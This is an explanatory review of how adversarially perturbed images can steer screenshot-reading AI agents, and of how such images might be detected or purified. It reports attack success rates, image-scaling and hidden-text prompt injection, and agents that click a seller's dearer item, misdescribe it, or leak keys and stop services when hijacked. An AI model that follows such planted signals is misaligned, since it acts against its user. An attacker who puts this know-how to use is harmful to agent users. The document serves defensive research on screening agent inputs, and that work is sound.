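# Limits on Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Hidden in Ordinary Images

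## What does it mean to screen an agent's images, and what does steganography offer?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image's pixels that alters a machine-learning model's output. Researchers first studied these perturbations as a weakness of image classifiers, but they are now also a problem for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Many agents read web pages and documents as pictures and then click, type and buy, so anyone who can place a picture on a page that an agent visits can try to steer the agent. Screening means examining images for signs of tampering before the agent acts on them. A similar problem arises in the older field of steganography, the practice of hiding a message in an innocent-looking object so that nobody notices it. Steganalysis is the task of deciding whether an object carries a hidden message.

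*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) studied agents that shop from screenshots. The user tells the agent to buy the cheapest option. A seller who wants it to click a more expensive product uploads a product photo with slightly altered pixels, but leaves the price, the page's code and the competitors' pictures unchanged. The attack worked in about four out of five trials on two agents built on open models, and in some of the logged explanations the agent described the expensive item as the most basic model. The setting was simplified, because the attacker could see the screenshot or knew the layout well enough to tell where the product would appear. A real merchant who uploads a photo in advance could not rely on having that information.

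### From pixels to a click

A digital image is an array of whole numbers from 0 to 255, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) treats an image with L rows and C columns as a list of n = 3LC such numbers. A small picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, and a screenshot of 1280 by 800 has about three million.

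A perturbation is an array of the same shape as the image array, and the attacker adds the two together. The perturbation budget is the largest change allowed to any one value. Qian and Kang used 8/255, which lets each value move by up to 8 steps in either direction, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget does not limit how many values change, and an attack may well change all of them. Many attacks compute in fractions, while the file stores whole numbers. Bonnet and colleagues point out that rounding can destroy part of a weak perturbation, sometimes enough to undo the attack.

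*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes can affect a model's output. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every value by the full budget ε, raising it where the weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative, the output rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. With a fixed budget, the shift therefore grows with the size of the image. For 150,528 values, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, it is about 47. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel one another, and typically shift the output by only about 0.12. The attack has a larger effect because it lines up with the model's weights, and a detector that works from the pixels alone cannot measure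 that alignment. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

The part of the agent that reads the screen is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for a current product of this kind, describes how the model and the application interact. The application captures a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the conversation so far. The model returns an action, such as a left click at given pixel coordinates. The application performs the action, then captures and sends a new screenshot. If a screenshot is too large, the application has to shrink it first. Anthropic counts the size of the result in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, so a screenshot of 1280 by 800 takes 1,334 patches. In such models, an encoder typically converts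 the image into lists of numbers, which the model processes together with the text of the instruction. The model then produces probabilities for the next piece of text, including the coordinates of the click.

Other agents choose from a list. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a web agent's work into four stages. First, the agent pairs the screenshot with a labeled list of clickable elements. The model then replies in free text, recommending, for example, a click on element 21. Ordinary program code extracts the command and discards the explanation. Finally, the browser carries out the command. Labels can change each time the page loads, so an attack that only makes the model output "21" may lead the agent to a competitor's product the next time.

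The seller's perturbation therefore has to survive resizing, a new position on the page and different surrounding content. The defender can look for it in the uploaded file, where it is intact, or in the screenshot, where it covers a small part of a much larger picture and resampling may already have blurred it.

### Scores and thresholds

A defender can train the model on adversarial images so that it resists them, filter the input to try to remove the perturbation, or make the model's behaviour depend on a secret key or on randomness. Bonnet and colleagues list these approaches alongside detection, which leaves the model unchanged and keeps suspicious images from reaching it.

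A detector gives each image a score and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) built a very simple detector. Its filter predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours, as half the sum of the four direct neighbours minus a quarter of the sum of the four diagonal ones. If all eight neighbours are 100, the prediction is 100, and a pixel of 104 differs from it by 4. These differences across the whole image form its residual, which is mostly noise and fine texture. The score is an average of the differences, with more weight on smooth regions, where prediction is more reliable. Schöttle and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 untouched training images, so that none of those images would raise a false alarm.

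Two numbers describe how a detector performs. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attack images that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary images that it flags. The table uses invented counts for 1,000 attack images and 1,000 ordinary ones to show how both rates change when the defender moves a single detector's threshold.

| Threshold | Attack images flagged | Ordinary images flagged | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
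|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 970 | 200 | 97% | 20% |
| Middle | 850 | 50 | 85% | 5% |
| High | 600 | 10 | 60% | 1% |

Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Guessing produces a diagonal line, on which the two rates are equal. A perfect detector's curve reaches the corner where the detection rate is 100% and the false-positive rate is zero. Changing the threshold moves the defender to another point on the same curve, so raising the curve requires a better score. A detection rate means little without its false-positive rate, which is why Bonnet and colleagues report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate of 5%.

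Commercial agents already have related screening. Anthropic's classifiers automatically scan what the computer use tool returns, including screenshots, and when they flag something, they steer the model to check whether an instruction really came from the user. Anthropic's post about its browser agent says its classifiers also look for manipulated images, hidden text and deceptive interface elements. Both systems target prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in content that the agent reads. Defences against it have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running that model failed in all 129 test scenarios. However, a perturbed product photo need not contain any instruction, so good results on prompt injection don't show how often the same defences would catch such a photo.

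### What each side knows

An attacker with white-box access has the model's code and weights, and can compute how its output responds to every pixel value. An attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs and see the outputs. A middle option, which Qian and Kang used against commercial models, is to design the perturbation on open models and hope that it transfers to the closed one.

Han and colleagues give their attacker the agent's code and its open-weight model in advance, but control of only one picture on the page during the attack. The attacker does not know the user's exact request or which other products will appear. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) divide the agent's surroundings into a trusted and an untrusted part. A seller can change their own listing, which is untrusted, but not the platform's design or anyone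 else's products. In the paper's image tests, the attacker altered a single picture, which took up less than 5% of the page's pixels, with a perturbation budget of 16/256.

An attacker who doesn't know about the detector designs the perturbation only for its effect on the target model, while one who does know also accounts for the detector. Schöttle and colleagues regard this adaptation as what makes an attacker strategic. A test that includes only attackers who ignore the detector is easier to pass than one with attackers who adapt to it.

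*Kerckhoffs in Prison* (Beneš and Böhme, 2024) lists what a steganalyst might know about a hidden message, and most of the list also applies to screening an agent's images. A defender who knows which cameras and processing produced the images can train a detector on similar ones, and one who knows the attack method can produce examples of it.

Knowing the original image helps far more than either, because the defender can compare the two versions. For the simplest kind of steganography, which writes the message into the last bit of selected pixel values, Beneš and Böhme put the remaining error at 2 to the power of minus the message length. The comparison fails only if every message bit matches the bit already in place, which has about a one in a million chance of happening for a 20-bit message. Defenders of agents will rarely have the original, because the seller supplies the photo and never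 has to share the untouched version. A stock picture that the manufacturer also publishes might be an exception, though a different crop or compression setting would make the two files differ even without an attack.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard model of steganography is a story proposed by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons in 1983 and retold in *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998). Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. All their letters pass through the warden, Willie, who will put them in solitary confinement if he detects an encrypted message, so they have to hide their message inside an innocuous one, using a secret key they have managed to share.

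The cover image is the untouched image, and the stego image is the same image after Alice has hidden a message in it. The payload is the number of hidden bits. Willie wins if he can tell stego images from cover images, even if he can't read the message. Anderson and Petitcolas offer a working definition of a secure scheme as one where he can't do this without the key. A passive warden only looks at what passes through, while an active warden also changes it, like the postal censors who moved the hands of watches in shipments.

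| Prisoners' problem | Agent that shops from screenshots |
|---|---|
| Alice, the sender | The seller |
| Cover image | The original product photo |
| Stego image | The altered photo |
| Payload | The effect on the model, such as a click on the dearer item |
| Bob, the receiver | The vision-language model |
| Passive warden | The screening system |
| Active warden | Resizing, compression or filtering before the model reads the image |
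| Secret key | No counterpart |

Papers on steganography often call the warden the attacker, because the warden attacks the hiding scheme. In screening an agent's images, "attacker" instead means whoever altered the image.

The comparison with steganography is nearly as old as the study of adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that many tiny changes to an image can add up, and they called the effect a sort of "accidental steganography" because a linear model responds to the one signal that lines up with its weights, even when the picture contains much stronger ones. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes a literal case, in which the perturbation is a hidden message and a network layer decodes it into another picture, while leaving natural images unaffected. The paper illustrates this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of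 tiny photographs.

Steganalysis appeals to defenders for a more practical reason. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, observe that hidden messages and adversarial perturbations both disturb the dependence between neighbouring pixels. In natural photographs that dependence follows regular patterns, which steganalysts already had good models of. Attackers can also borrow from steganography. Steganographers have worked out which pixels they can change with the least risk of notice, and Bonnet and colleagues apply that knowledge to adversarial images.

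### Where the comparison breaks down

Bob wants to receive Alice's message and has the key to extract it. The seller has no accomplice inside the agent, and has to use a model that somebody else trained for other purposes as the receiver. Alice can put her changes wherever they look least suspicious, provided Bob can still extract the message, but the seller has to change pixels that the model responds to, even if they are poor places to hide a change. The defender also has an advantage over Willie, who has no key and cannot read a letter the way Bob would. The company that runs an agent can give its own model the image and slightly changed copies of it, and see whether the answer changes, though it would still have to work out which answer was right.

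A perturbation also has more ways to fail than a secret letter. Anderson and Petitcolas contrast steganography with copyright marking, in which everybody may know that a mark is present and the opponent tries to make it useless. An adversarial perturbation can be noticed, like Alice's letter, or made useless, like a watermark. The defender may even destroy it by accident while resizing the picture.

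Steganography and adversarial attacks also differ in randomness. Bonnet and colleagues stress that steganographic embedding is random. Messages vary, and two stego images made from the same cover will almost surely differ. They describe an attack as always turning a given original into the same adversarial image. That is true of many attacks, but Qian and Kang's starts from a random perturbation. The distinction matters because the theory of steganographic security compares the probability distributions of cover images and stego images, and a process with a fixed result does not obviously have a distribution. The difference may be smaller than it looks. Beneš and Böhme note that the stego image is also fixed for Alice, who knows the cover and the key, and seems random only to a warden who doesn't know them. A defender who has never seen the seller's original is in much the same position as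 the warden.

Schöttle and colleagues see the main difference between steganography and adversarial attacks in where the two distributions of images come from. Cover images come from the world, but a steganographer makes the stego images, and the choice of method shapes what they look like as a group. An attack on a classifier starts from one natural class of images and aims for another, for instance from cats towards dogs, and the attacker has no influence over what natural cats or dogs look like. Bonnet and colleagues point out that a perfect adversarial example would therefore be distributed like natural images. Even a very good detector would then find no traces of manipulation. Agents do not sort pictures into fixed classes, but the shopping case has a similar problem. The seller might take an honest new photograph in which the product happens to look plain and cheap, and no analysis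 of the pixels could find anything wrong with it.

Real perturbations fall well short of this ideal. A cat photo still shows a cat after each pixel value has moved by at most 8 steps, so it is hardly a typical picture of a dog. The changes may also create relations between neighbouring pixels that are rare in photographs of either animal. Schöttle and colleagues therefore expected their detector to do better as the budget grew, because a larger budget lets the attack move the image further from the original.

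## How large a change does an attack on an agent need?

A larger change gives a detector more to find, so it matters how small a change can still work. An attacker who has the agent's model and a rough idea of the page can usually steer a click by changing each pixel value in one picture by at most 16/255, about 6% of the full range. An attacker who knows less succeeds less often with changes of that size, and must compensate with a larger change, a bigger picture or more computing time.

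### What researchers changed, and what happened

Han and colleagues tested their attack, WebMirage, on 2,250 tasks across 13 public websites and a sandboxed shop. On the public sites, they swapped one picture inside their own browser, so the real sites were unaffected. A trial counted as a success only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item. The researchers kept only tasks that the agent had completed without the attack by picking a different item, so every success changed the agent's choice. At 16/255, the attack succeeded 91.9% of the time on average.

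Chameleon, the strongest earlier attack in Han and colleagues' comparison, reached 17.4% with the same limit on pixel changes. It always aims at the same element label, so it can miss when the labels change. Han and colleagues work out the right label for each simulated page and target only the command within the model's reply. The failure of one attack at 16/255 is therefore weak evidence that changes of that size are harmless. The 91.9% slightly overstates how well their attack works, because they measured it on page arrangements they had also used to prepare the perturbation.

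On the retail tasks, the attack's average success rate was 73.2% with a perturbation budget of 8/255, 93.8% with the usual 16/255, and 98.9% with 32/255. Halving the usual budget therefore lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points, while doubling it raised the rate by only about five.

Wu and colleagues had earlier attacked agents built on GPT-4V and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models since replaced by newer ones. In each of their 200 tasks, the attacker had a goal, such as getting a product into the shopping cart or making the agent report a false price. Some of the agents used a captioner, a small open model that describes each picture in words for the main model. With full access to the captioner, the attacker reached the goal in 67% of tasks on GPT-4V and 31% on GPT-4o. In the GPT-4o agent, the captioner passed on the attacker's text 92% of the time, so most of the attacks that failed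 did so because the main model did not act on that text.

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tried to take over the computer itself in *MIP against Agent*. They hid perturbations in a desktop wallpaper and in a social media post, each covering about one-seventh of the screenshot. The agents ran on open Llama models. The perturbation limit was 25/255, but in the wallpaper the researchers faded the perturbation towards the edges of the patch, which lowered the average limit to about 3/255. The model had to write out a malicious program of 33 or 52 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly.

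In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) also checked what the computer did. They placed a 700 by 500 pixel patch on a web page, with a perturbation budget of about 32/255, and ran 600 trials on five open models. The model produced the attacker's text in 84.5% of trials. The agent's software recognised the text as the action the attacker intended in 47.0%, and the intended damage, such as a copied private key or a stopped service, occurred in 20.3%. One model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, produced the text every time but did no damage because the agent misclicked or repeated other actions.

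Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied chat models in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* and left agents to future work. Their images carry "meta-instructions" that affect how a model answers questions about the picture. For example, the model may describe a falling share price correctly but put a positive spin on it. On the open model MiniGPT-4, the share of positive answers rose from 18% to 26% at a perturbation size of 16/255 and to 44% at 32/255.

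| Study | Access to the model | Budget | Altered area | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Full | 16/255 | One picture on the page | The browser clicked the attacker's item | 91.9% |
| Wu and colleagues, with captioner | Full for the captioner, none for the main model | 16/256 | Under 5% of the page | The agent carried out the attacker's goal | 67% (GPT-4V), 31% (GPT-4o) |
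| Wu and colleagues, no captioner | None | 16/256 | Under 5% of the page | The agent carried out the attacker's goal | 10% (GPT-4o) |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Full | 25/255 | About one-seventh of the screenshot | The model wrote the exact program | 75–100% on new requests and screens |
| *AgentHijack* | Full | About 32/255 | 700 by 500 pixels | Files, settings or services changed | 20.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Full | 32/255 | The whole image | The answer had a positive tone | 44%, against 18% without an attack (MiniGPT-4) |

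The success rates are hard to compare because getting an agent to click on a product is much easier than getting it to produce a working terminal command. None of these attackers was trying to evade a detector of pixel changes, and doing so would have restricted them further.

### Models the attacker cannot inspect

Few things hinder an attacker more than losing access to the model. Han and colleagues designed perturbations on one model and tested them on others. The attacks succeeded 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on close relatives, such as a newer version of the same model, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models from different families. The perturbations still made the attacker's command more probable on all of those models, but seldom by enough to change the agent's click.

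An attack that requires an exact output can fail even on a model closely related to those it was designed for. Aichberger and colleagues made a single patch for three Llama models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on each, but it never worked on a fourth model from the same series. The model must produce every token of a 33-token program correctly, so a modest loss of the patch's influence is enough to make the attack fail, whereas Han and colleagues' attacker needs little more than one label.

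Wu and colleagues used four versions of CLIP, an open model that matches pictures with captions, as stand-ins for models they could not inspect. Using all four together, the attack made GPT-4V describe the altered picture as the attacker wanted 71% of the time, compared with 9% to 31% using any one alone. The attack succeeded much less often when an agent had to act on the picture. With GPT-4o, it succeeded 19% of the time if the model first captioned each picture separately, and 10% if it saw only the screenshot.

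Zhang and colleagues were less successful with GPT-4o. Images they prepared on MiniGPT-4 produced positive answers 31% to 47% of the time on other open models, but 23% of the time on GPT-4o, lower than the 28% for untouched images. These results come from old models and particular transfer methods, so they don't establish an upper limit on what an attacker could do to a current closed model.

### Exact targets

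An attack becomes harder as the attacker has to control more of the model's output. With the same budget, Han and colleagues' attack succeeded 70.4% of the time when it tried to control the model's whole reply (88 tokens on average) and 91.9% of the time when it concentrated on the parts that the agent's code uses (9.5 tokens on average).

The meta-instruction images show a similar difference between loose and exact demands. On MiniGPT-4, Zhang and colleagues got answers in Spanish 80% of the time, but answers containing a particular web address only 22% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the model, which answered in Spanish 79% of the time and included the address 11% of the time when the researchers made the same requests in text.

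A dishonest seller has one of the easier targets, since all the seller needs is a click on one item in a list.

### Changing pages and small pictures

A perturbation that works on one page can fail on another. In a placement test for *AgentHijack*, the patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at the position the researchers had prepared it for, but failed in all 96 trials at eight nearby positions. Aichberger and colleagues similarly found that patches they had prepared on a single screenshot worked every time on that screenshot and never on others.

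Attackers can make one patch work across many screenshots and requests without allowing a larger perturbation. Aichberger and colleagues prepared a patch on 12 screenshots and 12 user requests together, and it also worked on new ones. It succeeded every time with the model's randomness turned off, and 75% to 90% of the time at the highest randomness setting. A general patch took 20,000 to 28,000 rounds of computer adjustment, compared with 600 to 3,000 for a patch made for one screenshot. The researchers assumed that no desktop icon would cover the patch and that the altered post would be first in the feed.

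WebMirage also designs its attack to work on varied pages. Han and colleagues move the altered picture between the places where a product could appear, and fill the other places with different products. On page arrangements that were new to the attack, success fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points for shopping, accommodation and tutoring, and by 5.2 to 8.1 points for home services. In a harder test with four competing products, they changed both the neighbouring pictures and the position of the altered one, and the attack still worked 80.0% of the time under the largest shifts. Rewording the user's request lowered average success only from 94.1% to 89.8%.

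The size of the picture on the screen matters more. In a controlled version of the test, with four equally large pictures and a fixed budget of 16/255, Han and colleagues found these average success rates across five models:

| Share of the screenshot that the altered picture covers | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 2% | 62.8% |
| 5% | 85.3% |
| 10% | 97.4% |

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model gives a reason to expect this, because in it an attacker with a fifth of the area would need five times the budget to shift the output by the same amount. But even five percent of a 1280 by 800 screenshot contains about 154,000 values, slightly more than a whole 224 by 224 picture.

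An attack's success also depends on what else is on the screen. Wu and colleagues put an altered picture next to three ordinary ones on a blank background and asked a model to pick the first that fitted the attacker's description. When the altered picture was 128 pixels wide, the attack worked 29% of the time in a 2048-pixel screenshot and 45% of the time in a 512-pixel one. Adding text about the original picture to the page lowered these rates to 13% and 22%. Accurate text that the seller cannot edit, such as a product category assigned by the shop, may therefore offer some protection, at least against attacks that change what the picture seems to show.

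### Resizing and compression on the way to the model

A website may compress and shrink an uploaded picture, and the browser and the agent may then resize it again. *AgentHijack* attributes some of its failures on live pages to such changes but does not measure them separately.

Resizing an image does not reliably stop an attack by itself. Wu and colleagues designed their transfer attack on pictures only 180 pixels wide, and it worked about equally well at whatever size the pictures were given to GPT-4V. The low resolution helped the attack, and they think this is because fewer pixels leave less room to exploit quirks of the stand-in models that the target does not share.

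JPEG, the most common format for photographs, by contrast cuts the picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of every pattern, most coarsely for the finest ones. Rounding can erase a change smaller than the rounding step. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested how well this explains JPEG's effect by predicting which patterns would round back to their original values and comparing the prediction with how often the agent still answered correctly. The correlation was only 0.19 on photographs containing text and 0.26 on shop pages, so rounding is at most part of the explanation.

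The same researchers simulated an upload by halving the picture's width and height, compressing it at JPEG quality 75 and enlarging it again. An attack they designed to survive such processing succeeded on 37 of 60 shop pages before the upload and 31 of 60 after it. The attack could change pixel values by up to 64/255, a quarter of the full range, which people can see. Lin and colleagues regard visible changes as the realistic case for the web, because a perturbation has to survive the processing. The WebMirage results make this less certain, because 75.2% of those attacks at 16/255 still succeeded after JPEG compression at the same quality. However, Han and colleagues did not also halve the picture's size.

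### The defender as active warden

A defender can also act as an active warden, altering every picture without first deciding which ones are suspicious. This avoids false alarms, but the agent may then read ordinary pictures less well.

Han and colleagues fixed the attack at 16/255 and applied several simple treatments to all the product pictures on a page. Accuracy without any treatment was 100% because they had selected tasks that the agent could do.

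| Treatment | Accuracy on normal tasks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| Slight blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Random noise up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Blurring the image did not hurt the agent's performance on normal tasks, but it did little to weaken the attack. To halve the attack's success, the defender had to add random noise as large as the perturbation, and the agent then failed about two in five normal tasks. Noise is inefficient because random changes mostly cancel out, as in the linear model.

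JPEG compression worked far better in some other tests. Zhang and colleagues found that on MiniGPT-4 it reduced positive answers from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for untouched images. Lin and colleagues cite results for an attack called PRAC, in which JPEG at quality 75 cut the success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. The success rate rose to 53.3% when the attacker took the compression into account. Since the drop from JPEG was about 17 points for WebMirage and 72 for PRAC, a good result against one attack doesn't reliably predict the result against another.

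In Lin and colleagues' own tests, compressing images more harshly helped the defender less when the attacker had prepared for it. They first prepared an attack to survive JPEG qualities from 60 to 95, at a budget of 8/255. A defender who compressed at quality 20 kept 70.6% accuracy on questions about text in photographs. When they added an attack prepared for qualities down to 10, accuracy fell to 58.5%.

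Attackers who don't need to hide the change can also use a visible patch. When Zhang and colleagues tried this version of their attack, JPEG compression lowered its rate of positive answers only from 54% to 52%. Their findings on random noise are unclear, because they write that noise blocked the original attack, but their results table shows 66% positive answers with noise and 44% without.

Purification, a more ambitious treatment, uses a diffusion model, which is a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The defender adds enough noise to overwhelm the perturbation, then uses the network to reconstruct a plausible picture. This can also erase small details. Lin and colleagues report that *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that DiffPure, an early purifier, reduced an open model's accuracy on questions about text in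 photographs from 37.1% to 20.9%.

Much of that kind of damage comes from shrinking the picture to fit the diffusion model. Lin and colleagues ran a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer on pictures they first reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, as its designers do. The agent's accuracy on the text questions fell by 35.7 points. When they instead cut each picture into overlapping tiles at its original resolution and used a faster version of the purifier, accuracy fell by 4.0 points.

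They then compared the purifier with treatments that need less computation, using shop pages with five products each, where the attacker had altered the photo of one wrong product. They tested each page with eight visible perturbations and counted it as safe only if none of them changed the agent's choice. The purifier kept 85.0% of the pages safe and lowered performance on ordinary pages by 3.0 points. None of the other treatments that lowered performance by 3.0 points or less kept more than 40.0% safe. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% safe but lowered performance by 7.5 points.

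That is the best trade-off in any of these studies, though it was measured on 60 pages and against attackers who knew the agent's model but not that it had a purifier. Purification also takes time, because each run is partly random and keeping the loss on text questions to 4.0 points requires a majority vote over 20 runs. At 1.41 seconds per run, that takes about 28 seconds per picture if the runs are done one after another. A shop page needed four runs of about a second each. The delay would noticeably slow an agent that takes a new screenshot after every click, so a defender might purify only pictures from untrusted sources.

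### Defences that look at something other than the pixels

Some defences check parts of the agent's work other than the picture. Han and colleagues tested three of them on WebMirage. With WebSentinel, which searches page text for planted instructions, the attack still succeeded 86.5% of the time. WebGuard, which checks whether a proposed action is risky, had no effect, presumably because shopping agents routinely click on products.

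The third defence captions each picture separately and compares the captions with the agent's interpretation of the pictures. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the success rate of their attack on the captioner from 31% to nearly zero. It had almost no effect on WebMirage, which still succeeded 90.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues had already warned that an attacker could target the model that does the checking. In their tests, that model produced the attacker's caption 38% of the time, which they take as an upper limit on the success rate of such an attack.

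Han and colleagues also gave every clickable element a new random label at each step, so that the attacker could not predict which label to target. The attack's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but accuracy on normal tasks also fell, from 100% to 15.9%. Much of the apparent protection came from the models being barely able to use the unfamiliar labels. Training models to handle such labels might restore their accuracy, but might also make the attack work again.

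### Instructions written as text

An attacker can also put a written instruction into the picture in a form that people overlook. In 2026, Cisco researchers studied one such form, heavily degraded text that models can still read. The letters may be blurred, faint or distorted, but the model reads them like any other writing, so the attacker doesn't need access to the model or have to calculate how it responds to each pixel. The same picture can work on any model that reads well enough.

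Models' poor reading ability was once an obstacle to attacks that hide text in images. Zhang and colleagues tried hiding words in a barely visible shade, but the attack failed on all three of their open models, which could not even read black text on a white background. Models that read better remove that obstacle, but better reading does not make adversarial perturbations more effective.

A model can read a planted instruction without following it. When Han and colleagues added a written command to the page text beside the attacker's item, only 4.8% to 9.6% of attempts worked, though Wu and colleagues had earlier reached 40% with planted text on GPT-4o. Defenders can also look for written instructions by extracting the words with text recognition and checking them with a prompt-injection filter, but the recogniser has to read degraded text at least as well as the agent's model does.

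Image-scaling attacks use a picture that looks harmless at full size but reveals a readable instruction when software shrinks it for the model. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated them in 2025 on products that included Google's Gemini command-line tool.

Image-scaling attacks work because some methods of shrinking an image use only a few of its original pixels. If the software reduces width and height to a quarter and keeps one pixel from each block of 16, the other 15 have no effect on the result. An attacker can then control the entire small image by changing about 6% of the large image's pixels. Each of those pixels may change a great deal, so a small perturbation budget does not describe the attack. Methods that average over the whole block give the attacker much less control over the result.

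The defender can read the hidden instruction by inspecting the image after the last resizing step, exactly as the model receives it. Trail of Bits recommends showing that version to the user as well. An application that shrinks its own screenshots already has the final image, but one that sends large pictures to a remote service may have to get it from the service or shrink the pictures itself before sending them. Inspecting the model's exact input helps much less with an adversarial perturbation, because the altered product photo still looks like a product photo and contains no words.

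## How well could the best possible detector do?

A detector that works from the pixels alone has to rely on their statistics. A defender who knew exactly how often every possible image occurs among ordinary images and among attacked ones could work out which detector is best and how often it succeeds. No real defender knows that much, so this success rate is an upper limit for any detector given the same images.

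### The likelihood ratio

Let P₀(x) be the probability of an image x among ordinary images, and P₁(x) its probability among attacked ones. The likelihood ratio is L(x) = P₁(x) / P₀(x). If L(x) = 4, the image is four times as common among attacked images as among ordinary ones.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933, shows that the best detector flags an image x when L(x) exceeds a threshold T. No other detector with the same or a lower false-positive rate has a higher detection rate. Flagging x adds P₀(x) to the false-positive rate and P₁(x) to the detection rate. A defender who can tolerate only a limited false-positive rate should therefore start by flagging the images where P₁(x) is largest relative to P₀(x), which are the images with the highest L(x).

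In this invented example, there are only four kinds of image:

| Kind of image | Share of ordinary images | Share of attacked images | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| C | 15% | 30% | 2 |
| D | 5% | 20% | 4 |

A defender who can accept a 5% false-positive rate should flag only D, which catches 20% of attacks. A defender who can accept a 20% rate can flag both C and D, which catches 50%.

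### The distance between ordinary and attacked images

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of |P₁(x) − P₀(x)| over all images. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no image in common. In the example, it is half of 30 + 0 + 15 + 15 percentage points, or 0.3.

For any detector, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate equals the sum of P₁(x) − P₀(x) over the images it flags. That sum is largest when the detector flags exactly those images that are more common among attacks, and it then equals the total variation distance. So at a false-positive rate of a:

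detection rate ≤ a + total variation distance

At a false-positive rate of 20%, the limit in the example is catching 50% of attacks, which the best detector reaches. At 5%, the limit is 35%, but the best detector catches only 20%. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021) states the same limit in terms of errors: the false-positive rate plus the share of missed attacks must be at least one minus the distance.

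The inequality also applies to the agent's own model, because clicking or not clicking on a product is in effect a yes-or-no test of its picture. Suppose that on a certain page, the agent clicks on an expensive item 5% of the time when it has an ordinary photo and 90% of the time when it has an altered one. The two sets of photos must then be at least 0.85 apart. So an attack that reliably gets clicks the item's ordinary photos would not get can be detected, at least in principle. A click alone is weak evidence of an attack, since the agent also clicks on products with unaltered photos.

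The attacker can choose among many attacks, which gives them some control over P₁. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, considers detectors that judge an image's origin from its pixels while an adversary edits images to pass as genuine. The detector's margin is its average acceptance score for genuine images minus the highest average that edited images can reach. Yao proves that the best margin any detector can guarantee equals the smallest total variation distance between genuine and edited images that the adversary can achieve with the permitted edits. A better network, more training or keeping the detector secret cannot raise that limit, though secrecy can make the detector harder to attack. Applying the theorem to agents would require counting only edits that steer the agent, and Yao's experiments do not measure such edits.

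### Relative entropy

Total variation distance is awkward to calculate for something as large as an image. In steganography, researchers often use relative entropy instead, following Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*. With P₀ for cover images and P₁ for stego images, it is

D(P₀‖P₁) = Σ P₀(x) log [P₀(x) / P₁(x)]

Cachin calls a hiding scheme ε-secure if the relative entropy between the distributions of images with and without hidden content is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. At zero, the two distributions are identical and a detector can only guess. Relative entropy is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2.

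Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy in nats. A relative entropy of 0.02 nats therefore gives a distance of at most √0.01 = 0.1. At that distance, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 11% of attacks.

Pinsker's inequality is simple, but the cap it gives is often higher than it needs to be. Cachin's inequality uses the two error rates directly and, for the same figures, lowers the cap to about 4.4%. A detector that never flagged an ordinary image could catch at most 2% of perturbed images.

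Cachin also notes that processing an image cannot increase the relative entropy, so a filter or a neural network may make the evidence easier to use but cannot add to it. More images can add evidence, because relative entropies add up over independent images. If one seller posts 100 altered photos at 0.02 nats each, the total is 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how accurate a detector could be.

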